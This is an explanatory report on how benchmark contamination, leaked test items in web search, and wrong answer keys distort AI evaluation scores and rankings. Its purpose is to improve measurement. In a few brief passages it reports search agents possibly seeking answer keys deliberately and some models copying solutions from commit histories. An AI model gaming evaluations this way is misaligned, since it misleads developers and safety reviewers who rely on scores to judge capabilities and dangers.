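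A model also hasn't necessarily learned a question just because it is online. On eight of the twelve benchmarks in the study, accuracy was slightly lower on the questions that the tool found online. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the tool found 47% online, and the ten models averaged 76% on those and 78% on the rest. For MMLU, it found 45% of the sampled questions online, and the models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. That gap could have a cause other than contamination, since questions that appear on flashcards and tutoring sites may cover better-known material.

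Another sign of memorisation is agreement with wrong answer keys, but that requires a benchmark with known errors.

### Facts newer than the model

A more reliable protection is to ask about something that happened after the model's training data ends. *LiveSearchBench* does this with new Wikidata facts, and *YourBench* does it with documents. *YourBench* introduced the Tempora-0325 collection to test whether models use the document they are given or rely on memory. It has 7,368 public documents, all published after 1 March 2025, including government and company documents, legal and medical texts, and news.

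In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with knowledge cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, so none should have learned much from the documents, which were published in March 2025.

A new document can contain old facts, though. A legal notice from April 2025 may quote a law from 1990, and a news story usually includes some history. A model can answer questions about these old facts without having seen the document. The builder should therefore check the date of the fact as well as the date of publication.

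The protection also expires, because developers train each new generation of models on more recent web text. The training data for a 2026 model may include everything in Tempora. It may also include the questions, because *YourBench* published more than 150,000 question-and-answer pairs based on the collection. The same test can therefore be clean for an older model and contaminated for a newer one, which would make progress between them look larger than it was.

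LiveBench, a set of maths, coding, reasoning and language tasks, limits contamination by regularly adding questions and retiring old ones. It draws on recent material such as competitions, research papers and news, which models are less likely to have seen in training. However, scores from different editions are not directly comparable, since one edition may be harder than another. To compare an old model with a new one, the builder has to run both on the same questions.

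Retesting models from earlier studies isn't always possible. When Zhang and colleagues wanted to retest the four models from an earlier study of programming problems, the developers had already withdrawn two of them.

### When rewording hides the fall in accuracy

Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the older questions leaked into its training data, the model should do worse on the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues studied whether this drop in accuracy depends on how the questions are written.

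They took dated descriptions of events from Wikipedia's current events archives and turned them into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o4-mini then reworded each question but kept the options and the correct answer. Three older OpenAI models answered both versions. The table gives accuracy after the cutoff minus accuracy before it, in percentage points, and how much rewording changed this gap:

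| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

On average, the fall shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9. For GPT-4 it became a rise.

A fall in scores on questions about events isn't in itself a sign of anything improper, because a model can't be expected to know what happened after its training. The effect of rewording is surprising, since a model that knows about an event should recognise it in other words. The models may have partly remembered the original sentences, but o4-mini could also have made the newer questions easier, for instance by adding context. The gaps alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

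Small gaps are also hard to measure. If accuracy is near 50%, a builder needs about 19,000 questions on each side of the cutoff to distinguish a one-point gap from chance, but only about 330 for a 7.6-point gap. GPT-4o-mini's drop in accuracy is therefore the easiest to trust. GPT-4 can't have read about the newer events, so its better score on them must be due to chance or to differences between the questions.

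Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with research papers. They used o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions from maths and physics papers published over 26 months. Across eight models, accuracy was an average of 2.2 points higher on papers published after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. The team then hid words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill the gaps. On this task, accuracy as graded by a judge model fell after the cutoff by between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

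This comparison is less direct than the one with Wikipedia events, because completing a sentence and working through a problem require different skills. The programming problems are a closer parallel. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, but the clear drop disappeared when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

The absence of a fall therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean. Rewording may hide the memorization that the comparison is meant to detect. A change in difficulty can also cancel the effect of memorization. If memorization adds three points on the older questions but the newer ones are easier by the same amount, the gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a change in difficulty may explain the rise on their generated questions, because the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones.

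They also ran a more direct test on OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and made one fill-in-the-gap question and one generated question from each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer, to rank 10,000 documents, including the 40 papers.

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-gap questions | Generated questions |
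|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| In the top three | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The model had trained on all these papers, yet for 30 of the generated questions the source was not among the three most influential documents. This supports the view that a new question weakens the link to its source. Some link remains, however, because the method ranked the right paper first seven times, while choosing at random among just the 40 papers would have done so about once.

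The sample is small, and the rankings are estimates. Some of the difference may also be because the fill-in-the-gap questions repeat the paper's own sentences, which makes the source easy to identify even if training on it did not help the model answer.

A model may sometimes remember a test question even after it has been reworded. In an audit described in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, several copies of a model each delete part of a question, reword the rest and add irrelevant details. Another copy then answers from their combined notes. If it scores higher this way than from a full version of the question, the gain counts in the audit as a sign that the fragments triggered the model's memory of the test. Several models showed such gains. But the audit used only 100 questions, so a gain of a few points could be due to chance, and seeing several rewordings might also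 make a question easier to understand.

### Documents about things that never happened

A builder can avoid old facts by inventing new ones. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, hired a company whose writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions per document, 89,770 in all. One document describes a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" on 15 October 2023, and one of its questions is which incident took place on that date.

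About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document, by design, because the people who wrote them saw only a summary. A model should respond to these by saying that the document doesn't contain the answer.

Monteiro and colleagues compared the results with those on TriviaQA, an older reading test based on real facts. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Every model tested on both sets had higher recall on TriviaQA, which the team takes as a hint that models rely on memory as well as reading. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the style of their documents and answers.

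Another advantage of invented documents is that a reading test can treat them as true by definition. The answer key only has to match the text, so a mistake about the real world can't make it wrong.

But such a benchmark can't measure what a model knows about the world, or whether it can find real information and choose between conflicting sources. Nobody can check a doubtful answer against a second source. Writing by hand is also slow. Each document took workers 60 to 90 minutes, for which they earned a combined 620 rupees (roughly $7). A language model could write the documents more cheaply, but it might reuse familiar names and plots that other models could guess.

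Invented facts also protect against contamination only until someone publishes them. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues divided the documents into five sets and released them one at a time. They considered the first set potentially leaked as soon as they had sent it to outside companies' models for testing. The last set came out in June 2025, so newer models may have trained on all five.

### Running the test with and without the page

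A builder who wants to keep real facts can measure how much a model has already learned about them by running the test twice, once with only the question (a closed-book run) and once with the source page as well.

In an invented example, a builder writes 400 four-option questions from old web pages and another 400 from pages about events after the model's cutoff. The model scores as follows:

| Source of the questions | Without the page | With the page |
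|---|---|---|
| Old pages | 62% | 94% |
| New pages | 28% | 93% |

Random guessing would score 25%. If the model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, its closed-book score is K + 0.25 × (1 − K). A score of 62% on the old pages therefore means it knows about 49% of the answers. For the new pages, the figure is 4%.

The 62% is the result the builder wants if the benchmark is meant to test stored knowledge. Memory may make the old pages a poor test of reading, because the model could have answered about half of the questions without them. But the model does almost as well on the new pages when it can read them, so memory adds little to its reading score unless the new pages happen to be easier.

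If the model had instead scored 80% on the new pages, the builder would need to find out whether those pages were harder to read or whether memory had raised the score on the old ones.

The builder can also compare the two runs question by question. Suppose the results for the 400 questions from old pages are:

| | Right with the page | Wrong with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the page | 240 | 8 |
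| Wrong without the page | 136 | 16 |

The 136 questions that the model gets right only with the page are the best evidence that it can read. The 16 that it gets wrong both with and without the page are worth checking, because the page may not support the answer key. The 8 that it gets right only without the page are also worth checking. Some will be lucky guesses, but in others the page may contradict a correct answer key.

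Scoring reading only on the 152 questions that the model missed without the page gives 136 out of 152, or 89%. This selection works like a difficulty filter. Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to be in that group, so part of the drop from 94% to 89% may come from errors in the benchmark.

A correct closed-book answer doesn't show where the model learned the fact. The model may have read the Harwick page, a guidebook or a copy of the benchmark, or it may have guessed. In a reading test, the builder can avoid this problem by changing the fact on the page. Changing the building's opening year from 1911 to 1921, for example, makes 1921 the correct answer, and a model that still answers 1911 is relying on memory. The builder must also change anything else on the page that depends on the date, such as a mention of the building's centenary in 2011, or the page will support both answers.

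## What counts as contamination when the tested model can search the web

Search-time contamination is a particular risk with search agents, which are models that run web searches and read the results before answering.

### Test sets on a hosting site

Han and colleagues measured contamination by running three Perplexity search agents on SimpleQA, the science benchmark GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions. Copies of all three benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The team counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a web address containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

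The paper gives an overall figure of about 3%, which matches the HLE results best. The rate was 3.4% for all three agents on HLE, 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA. Pooling all the runs gives 2.1%.

When the team reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies had raised the agents' overall HLE scores by only about half a point. The paper's example of a close result on HLE is OpenAI's o3 leading o4-mini by 2.2 points, so a leak of this size would rarely change a ranking.

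The true effect could be larger, because blocking one site leaves copies elsewhere. When the team limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the newer pages may have contained copies, but others may have had other useful information. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

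Rerunning the contaminated GPQA questions with Hugging Face blocked was more informative than comparing them with other questions. One of the agents did worse on the rerun, which suggests that the copies had helped it. The comparison didn't show this, because the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions were probably harder than average, and the copies had made up the difference.

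### Three levels of leak

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked beyond a single site and distinguished three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include an address that seems to lead to the benchmark or to a site with exam questions. A program checks each address against a list of patterns.
- **Question-context leakage.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its original context, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's.
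- **Explicit answer leakage.** The page contains both the question and its answer. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro judges this, and is told to require long word-for-word matches with the question. A similar medical case with a patient of a different age doesn't count.

The first level is very broad. Its patterns include "test", "quiz" and "question", which, taken literally, would flag a hospital's page about blood tests if its address contained "test".

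The team measured the detector's accuracy only for answer leaks. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 94.9% on the benchmark MedQA and 100% on Medbullets. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 83.3% on Medbullets. The team has no recall figure for MedQA because people checked only the cases the detector had flagged.

The recall figure comes from very few cases. The detector flagged only ten steps in all the Medbullets runs, so 83.3% must be either five of six cases or ten of twelve. For five of six, the 95% interval is 44% to 97%.

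The main experiment ran an open search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. The table counts a question as flagged if any of the three levels occurred:

| Benchmark | Questions | Flagged | Answer leaked | Accuracy after an answer leak | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 97% (33 of 34) | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 98% (41 of 42) | 94.9% |
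| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 95% (481 of 507) | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 74% (17 of 23) | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 100% (3 of 3) | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 89% (8 of 9) | 76.2% |

MedMCQA accounts for 82% of the questions with leaked answers. It takes its questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which many exam-preparation sites reproduce.

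According to the paper, accuracy exceeds 95% after an answer leak however hard the benchmark is, but on MedXpertQA it was only 74%. One possible reason is that websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent at first in some runs. Still, 74% is far above the agent's overall score on that benchmark.

### Whether leaked questions are as hard as the others

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure matches the gap on HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on the unflagged ones. The comparison assumes that flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard.

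The agent scored 8.4 points higher on flagged questions than on unflagged ones, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 22 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from 66 questions for which the only sign of a leak was a suspicious address in the search results. The answer leaked for only three of the 149 questions, which added at most about 2 points to the agent's score.

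On MedMCQA, the agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the unflagged questions, probably because the flagged questions were harder. An agent that is stuck keeps searching, and each search is another chance to retrieve a flagged address. The same calculation therefore makes contamination appear to lower the score by 3 points, even though the agent got 95% of the questions with leaked answers right.

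A better estimate for MedMCQA accounts for how many of the 507 leaked questions the agent would have answered correctly anyway. With web search off, it scored 72.5% on the whole benchmark. With search on, it scored about 85% on the questions whose answers didn't leak. Applying these rates to the 507 questions suggests that the leaks added between 2.5 and 5.4 points. This estimate still assumes that the leaked questions were of ordinary difficulty. If they were harder, the leaks added more. Rerunning the leaked questions with the leaking pages blocked would avoid this assumption.

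A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

### Separating the source of a fact from a copy of the item

In a test of web search, the agent's task is to find each item's source article. Counting this as a leak, as Wang and colleagues do, would penalise the agents that search best.

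Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that can search PubMed, a database of medical research. They found no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, they report a leak rate of 78% in the main text and 65% in the appendix. They conclude that the risk comes from overlap between the pages an agent can search and the benchmark's source material. But a search benchmark built from web pages needs that overlap, because an agent can't find a fact without access to its source.

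CAISI more usefully defines solution contamination as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. Someone researching Harwick's library could read the town's website, but would not normally find a page that pairs the exact test question with the expected answer.

This suggests that, for web-sourced items, retrieving a copy of the item is always contamination, while retrieving a source is contamination only if it lets the model skip the work the benchmark is meant to test. A page is a copy if it pairs the question, or a recognisable rewording of it, with the answer, or if its answer came from the benchmark. A page that reports the fact independently is a source.

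The rule gives these results in three cases:

- **The town's page about the Harwick library.** This is a source, so an agent that finds 1911 there has passed a test of search fairly. A blog post that discusses the benchmark and gives 1911 as the answer is a copy.
- **An exam-preparation site with a MedMCQA question and its answer.** The page may be older than the benchmark and so not derived from it, as Han and colleagues' definition requires. Under this rule it is a copy, because it leaves the agent nothing to work out.
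- **The PubMed article behind a PubMedQA question.** This is a source, and finding it is fair in a test of search. In a test of interpreting a study's data it would be contamination, because the article also gives its authors' conclusions.

A detector that compares wording may mistake an item's source page for a leaked copy of the item, since generators often borrow phrases from the source. The benchmark's builder can reduce this problem by storing the source page's URL with each item and having a person check any match on that page before counting it as a leak.

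### Rerunning the questions with leaks removed

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp scores. In one set-up, a coordinating agent divided each question among several search agents. An improved detection system later flagged 11 correct answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The model answered 8 of them correctly again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

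Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94%, a correction nearly four times as large. This would have been too harsh, because the model could evidently solve most of these questions without the leak. The three failures may not all be due to the missing leak, because at its usual success rate the model would fail one or two of any 11 questions on a second attempt.

Anthropic corrected the best single-agent score by the harsher method, marking three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. This lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The two corrected scores aren't quite comparable as a result, though the difference is tiny.

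Anthropic made the same corrections for a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The multi-agent test again had 11 flagged answers, but only 5 were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a fixed share of flagged answers will still be correct after a rerun.

### Blocking pages

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from opening pages that may contain test items. *Glasseek* (2026), which describes how to train and test search agents, filters the agent's queries, the search results and the pages it tries to open. The filter blocks Hugging Face dataset pages, GitHub repositories and web addresses containing benchmark names.

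A blocklist lets the agent keep searching the live web, so the test stays fairly realistic, but it can only block known copies. Anthropic's list for HLE has 27 patterns, some covering whole sites, such as huggingface.co, and others covering a single blog post, social media post or discussion thread. Few people would have thought to block those individual pages in advance. Anthropic also had a model review every transcript for leaks and people check the ones it flagged, yet an improved system later found three more cases. Agents may also look for an answer key deliberately.

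Han and colleagues found that many benchmark copies on Hugging Face lacked the canary string, a marker that benchmark builders add so that developers can exclude the text from training data. Some uploaders had removed it. A filter that searches for the string would miss any copy without it.

Broad blocking can remove legitimate sources along with copies. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models without tools answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6.2% when the models could search a collection from which the team had removed every supporting document. The models no longer gave some answers that they had gotten right without tools. Blocking too much may therefore make an agent look worse than it would without search.

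People can make finer distinctions. In *RMA* (2026), which tests agents on research mathematics, a reviewer checks every web page before the agent can use it and rejects any that reproduces, summarises or points to a known solution. This follows the rule about copies and sources much more closely, but it is slow, and two reviewers may decide differently. Neither method makes a test fully repeatable, because web pages and search rankings keep changing.

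### Searching a fixed collection

A builder can avoid those changes by giving every agent the same stored documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this for BrowseComp. OpenAI's o3 searched for pages that supported each known answer, and people checked them and looked for missing evidence. The team then added pages on related subjects that didn't support the answer. The final collection has 100,195 documents and covers 830 of the original 1,266 questions. The team dropped the other questions mostly because o3 found no evidence, a page couldn't be downloaded or people couldn't complete the evidence. The checking took 14 students more than 400 hours.

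With a fixed collection, researchers can change the search engine and keep everything else the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a keyword search and 70.1% with one that compares meaning. On the live web, a similar change to a search company's software could be mistaken for a 14-point difference between models. The builder also needs to search a fixed collection only once for copies of the test items.

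The main drawback of a fixed collection is that it is less realistic than the live web, because it contains the evidence for every question and little that is unrelated to the benchmark. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus but 26.3% on BrowseComp with live search. The difference can't be attributed to the fixed collection alone, because the search engines also differed and BrowseComp-Plus leaves out questions for which evidence was hard to collect.

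Chen and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by adding nearly ten million web documents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% when it searched by meaning, but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% when it searched by keyword. They conclude that the smaller collection is large enough for comparing systems. However, they tested only two models in this experiment, both scoring about 10% or less, so the results are weak evidence about strong agents.

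Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, used a collection of 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled without reference to the questions. This is more realistic, but the collection lacks the evidence for many questions. The release has 423 questions from four benchmarks, only 80 of them from BrowseComp-Plus. More than 40% of the 423 needed changes to the wording, the conditions or the answer.

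Limiting search to a fixed document collection doesn't remove what a model learned in training. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of those 80 questions without searching and 85.0% with search, so closed-book runs are still useful.

### Private questions and published logs

If the questions are never published, an agent can't retrieve a copy but can still search the live web, which keeps the test realistic. However, outside researchers can't rerun the test or check the answer key for errors, which is a serious drawback for machine-written questions. Releasing questions with restricted access is also an unreliable way to keep them private. HLE and GPQA required users to request access on Hugging Face, but some people with access uploaded open copies.

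New questions give similar protection for a while. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 human-written questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old when the team built the benchmark. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally hard. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to models knowing less about the new facts, but copies of BrowseComp questions on the live web could also explain part of it. LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face, so later agents may be able to find its questions there.

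Search logs let other people find leaks without making the test less realistic, though they don't prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues chose Tongyi DeepResearch for their main experiment partly because it records every query, page and reasoning step. For the commercial agents, they had only final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages, so they couldn't trace when a leak occurred or how it changed the answer.

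Full logs can also become a source of contamination, because they contain the questions and often the answers. *Glasseek* lists access to earlier agents' solution records among the leaks it reports. A builder can reduce this risk by giving auditors the full logs privately, publishing the leak counts and corrected scores immediately, and releasing the logs only after retiring the questions.

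## Whether wrong questions change the comparison between models

Some benchmark builders accept a share of wrong answer keys because they mainly want to rank models. If a wrong key lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues for relying on rankings in general because they carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

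The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect only one label per item. The builder can presumably spend the savings on more items.

ImageNot is weaker evidence for language models, though. Every model in that experiment learned from the same data, so none had trained on test answers that the others hadn't. Developers train language models on different collections of web text, and one collection may include a benchmark that another lacks.

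Errors matter more when the score itself is important or when the models being compared have similar scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can misrepresent what models can do, and OpenAI uses such results in deployment and safety decisions. *From Small to Large* advises caution about gaps of less than one point between leading models until someone has examined the questions with the same precision.

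### What a wrong key does to a score

A model's expected score is

observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × m,

where e is the share of items with wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m is the share of wrong keys that it matches.

Suppose 15% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. One model gets 95% of the other questions right and matches 2% of the wrong answers, so it scores 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.02, or 81%. A second model gets only 90% of the other questions right but has memorised half the wrong answers. It scores 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 84%, which puts the weaker model three points ahead.

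Without memorisation, the models would have stayed in the same order. On four-option questions, a model with true accuracy a that picks at random among the other options when it misses will match a randomly wrong key (1 − a)/3 of the time. That is 1.7% for the first model and 3.3% for the second, which gives scores of 81% and 77%. Random errors therefore shrink the gap from five points to four. They otherwise do little harm to the comparison, because items that both models miss have the same effect as shortening the benchmark.

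In general, a rival can erase a lead in true accuracy of up to

e/(1 − e) × (difference in m).

With 15% wrong keys and a difference of 0.48, as in the example, that is 8.5 points. With 3% wrong keys it is 1.5 points, so the better model would have kept its five-point lead.

The example's 15% is the share of questions that reviewers judged invalid in *YourBench*. Some of those questions had correct keys, so e was probably below 15% there. An m of 0.5 is high for a model that works out its own answers, but the reward model that Land and Bikel tested matched 78% of the wrong keys on its list. Most of those keys were for questions with two options.

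### Evidence that rankings survive

*YourBench*'s rebuilt MMLU tests ranked eight models in the same order as the originals, based on average scores over the seven subjects (a rank correlation of 1). Two random orderings of eight models have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching, so the new tests measure something similar.

But the models were easy to rank, because they ranged from Llama 2 7B to much larger and newer models, and some averages were more than 25 points apart. Where models scored close together, the order matched partly by luck. Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B by 0.4 points on the new questions, but each of those averages has a standard error of about one point.

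The agreement was also much weaker within subjects. Across all 56 pairs of a model and a subject, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30, partly because the subjects changed in difficulty by different amounts. Most models did better on the new virology questions than on the originals, but in social science, seven of the eight models fell from 80–92% on the originals to 46–52% on the new questions. Wrong answer keys would compress scores in this way, but so could hard questions.

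When a benchmark compares only a few models, the rank correlation can stay high even if the top model changes. Among eight models, swapping any two neighbours, including the top two, still gives a correlation of 0.98. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, describes an audit in which people corrected the judge model's errors on 50 images from five models. After the corrections, the leader stayed first and the next two swapped places, giving a rank correlation of 0.90. The paper says this doesn't show that judge errors are negligible across the benchmark.

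*From Small to Large* gives evidence from twelve models and 3,076 medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys for the paper and raised 136 flags. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, re-examined every flag and upheld 125. Only 25 of these were for wrong or outdated keys, while the other 100 were for ambiguous questions or equally good alternative answers.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order only by breaking a tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had both scored 86.83%, and afterwards Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. These scores imply that Pro had matched 28 of the flagged keys and Flash 19, so even closely related models can differ somewhat in m.

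Removing the 125 questions tested the ranking less severely than it might seem, because all twelve models had missed 65 of them and removing those could not change the order. Only the other 60, or 2% of the benchmark, could change it. The audit also skipped 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed but the twelve did not all get the same result. These may include questions where the answer key marks all four leaders wrong and a weaker model right, which is a typical sign of an error in the key. The audit is therefore better evidence about the order of the leaders than about how far they are ahead of the other eight.

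Guo found somewhat more movement in the rankings on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because a model had failed to classify them. According to a relabelling, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. When Guo scored models against the objects people had found in those images, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, perhaps because it lost credit for some wrong labels it had matched while gaining credit elsewhere.

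### When correcting the keys changes the order

The strongest evidence against relying on rankings is in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026). They studied agents that turn plain-English questions into database queries, and found errors in 52.8% of the items in part of BIRD, a popular benchmark for this task. For example, one question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the answer key also counts kindergarten.

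Jin, Zhu and their colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 items and reran 16 agents on the old and new versions. Agents moved by up to nine places in the ranking. One agent, CHESS, went from seventh to first as its score rose from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32. The sample was not unusual, since the agents' order on the uncorrected items had a correlation of 0.85 with their order on the full set.

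How much the ranking changes is uncertain. With 16 agents, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. A score of 62% on 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points, so agents with similar ability can easily swap ranks by chance.

Some agents' scores fell by as much as 7% in relative terms after the corrections. A score can fall only if the agent had matched more of the wrong answer keys than the corrected ones. One possible reason is that developers had tuned some agents on BIRD's training data, from which the agents could have learned the annotators' habits. The argument for rankings assumes that errors are random with respect to the agents, which would not hold in that case.

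Contamination, like wrong questions, can change the comparison between models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-task programming benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the flawed tasks had hidden tests that rejected working solutions.

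Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. If all 31 tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, e was at least 16% and GPT-5.2's m was about 0.38, not far from the invented example. The 31 tasks were worth six points on the benchmark, enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead of a slightly better model that had never seen them.

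### Scores that did not hold up

A correction can raise every score by many points even if the ranking stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction to a mathematics benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. If none of the faulty problems accepted a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.

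In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher then classed 200 of the flagged tasks (27.4% of all public tasks) as broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made months earlier.

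The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. About 25% of the benchmark had other faults, and the model must have passed at least a fifth of those tasks, even if it passed everything else. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

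These programming, database and mathematics benchmarks don't test facts from the web, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often generated questions about such facts are wrong. But the formula applies to any answer key, and these cases show that expert authorship and earlier review don't guarantee a low e.

### How many errors each claim can tolerate

The following table applies the formula to four error rates. The second column is the score of a perfect model that matches no wrong keys. The last two show the largest lead in true accuracy that a rival can erase by matching 10 or 50 percentage points more of the wrong keys:

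| Wrong keys | Perfect model's score | Lead erased (10 points more) | Lead erased (50 points more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 95% | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 15% | 85% | 1.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 30% | 70% | 4.3 points | 21.4 points |

For a ranking, the tolerable error rate depends on the gap between the models and on whether any may have memorised the answer keys. An error rate of 15% is acceptable for separating models that are 10 points apart, unless the errors heavily favour one of them. For models half a point apart, even 3% is too much if one matches 17 percentage points more of the wrong keys than the other. Few benchmarks have error rates low enough to separate models that close. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

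A claim that a model has passed a threshold is harder to support, because it depends on the model's true accuracy. If the observed score is S, the true accuracy lies between

(S − e)/(1 − e) and S/(1 − e).

If a model scores 84% on a benchmark where 15% of the answer keys are wrong, its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions is between 81% and 99%. It is 81% if the model matched every wrong key and 99% if it matched none. With 3% wrong keys, the range is 83.5% to 86.6%. Sampling error widens both ranges.

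A benchmark's error rate should be well below the gap between the model's score and the threshold. This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the threshold is 80% and the model scores 70% on a test where 15% of the answer keys are wrong, the model appears to be safely below the threshold, but its true accuracy could be 82%.

Claims that models have reached a ceiling require the lowest error rate, because a wrong key looks just like a question that no model can answer. The first model in the worked example loses 19 points, and more than three-quarters of that loss comes from wrong keys. If the best models score 97%, a builder needs an error rate below about 1.5% to claim that most of their remaining failures are real. By the spot-check arithmetic, showing that the rate is this low takes a random sample of about 200 items with no errors.

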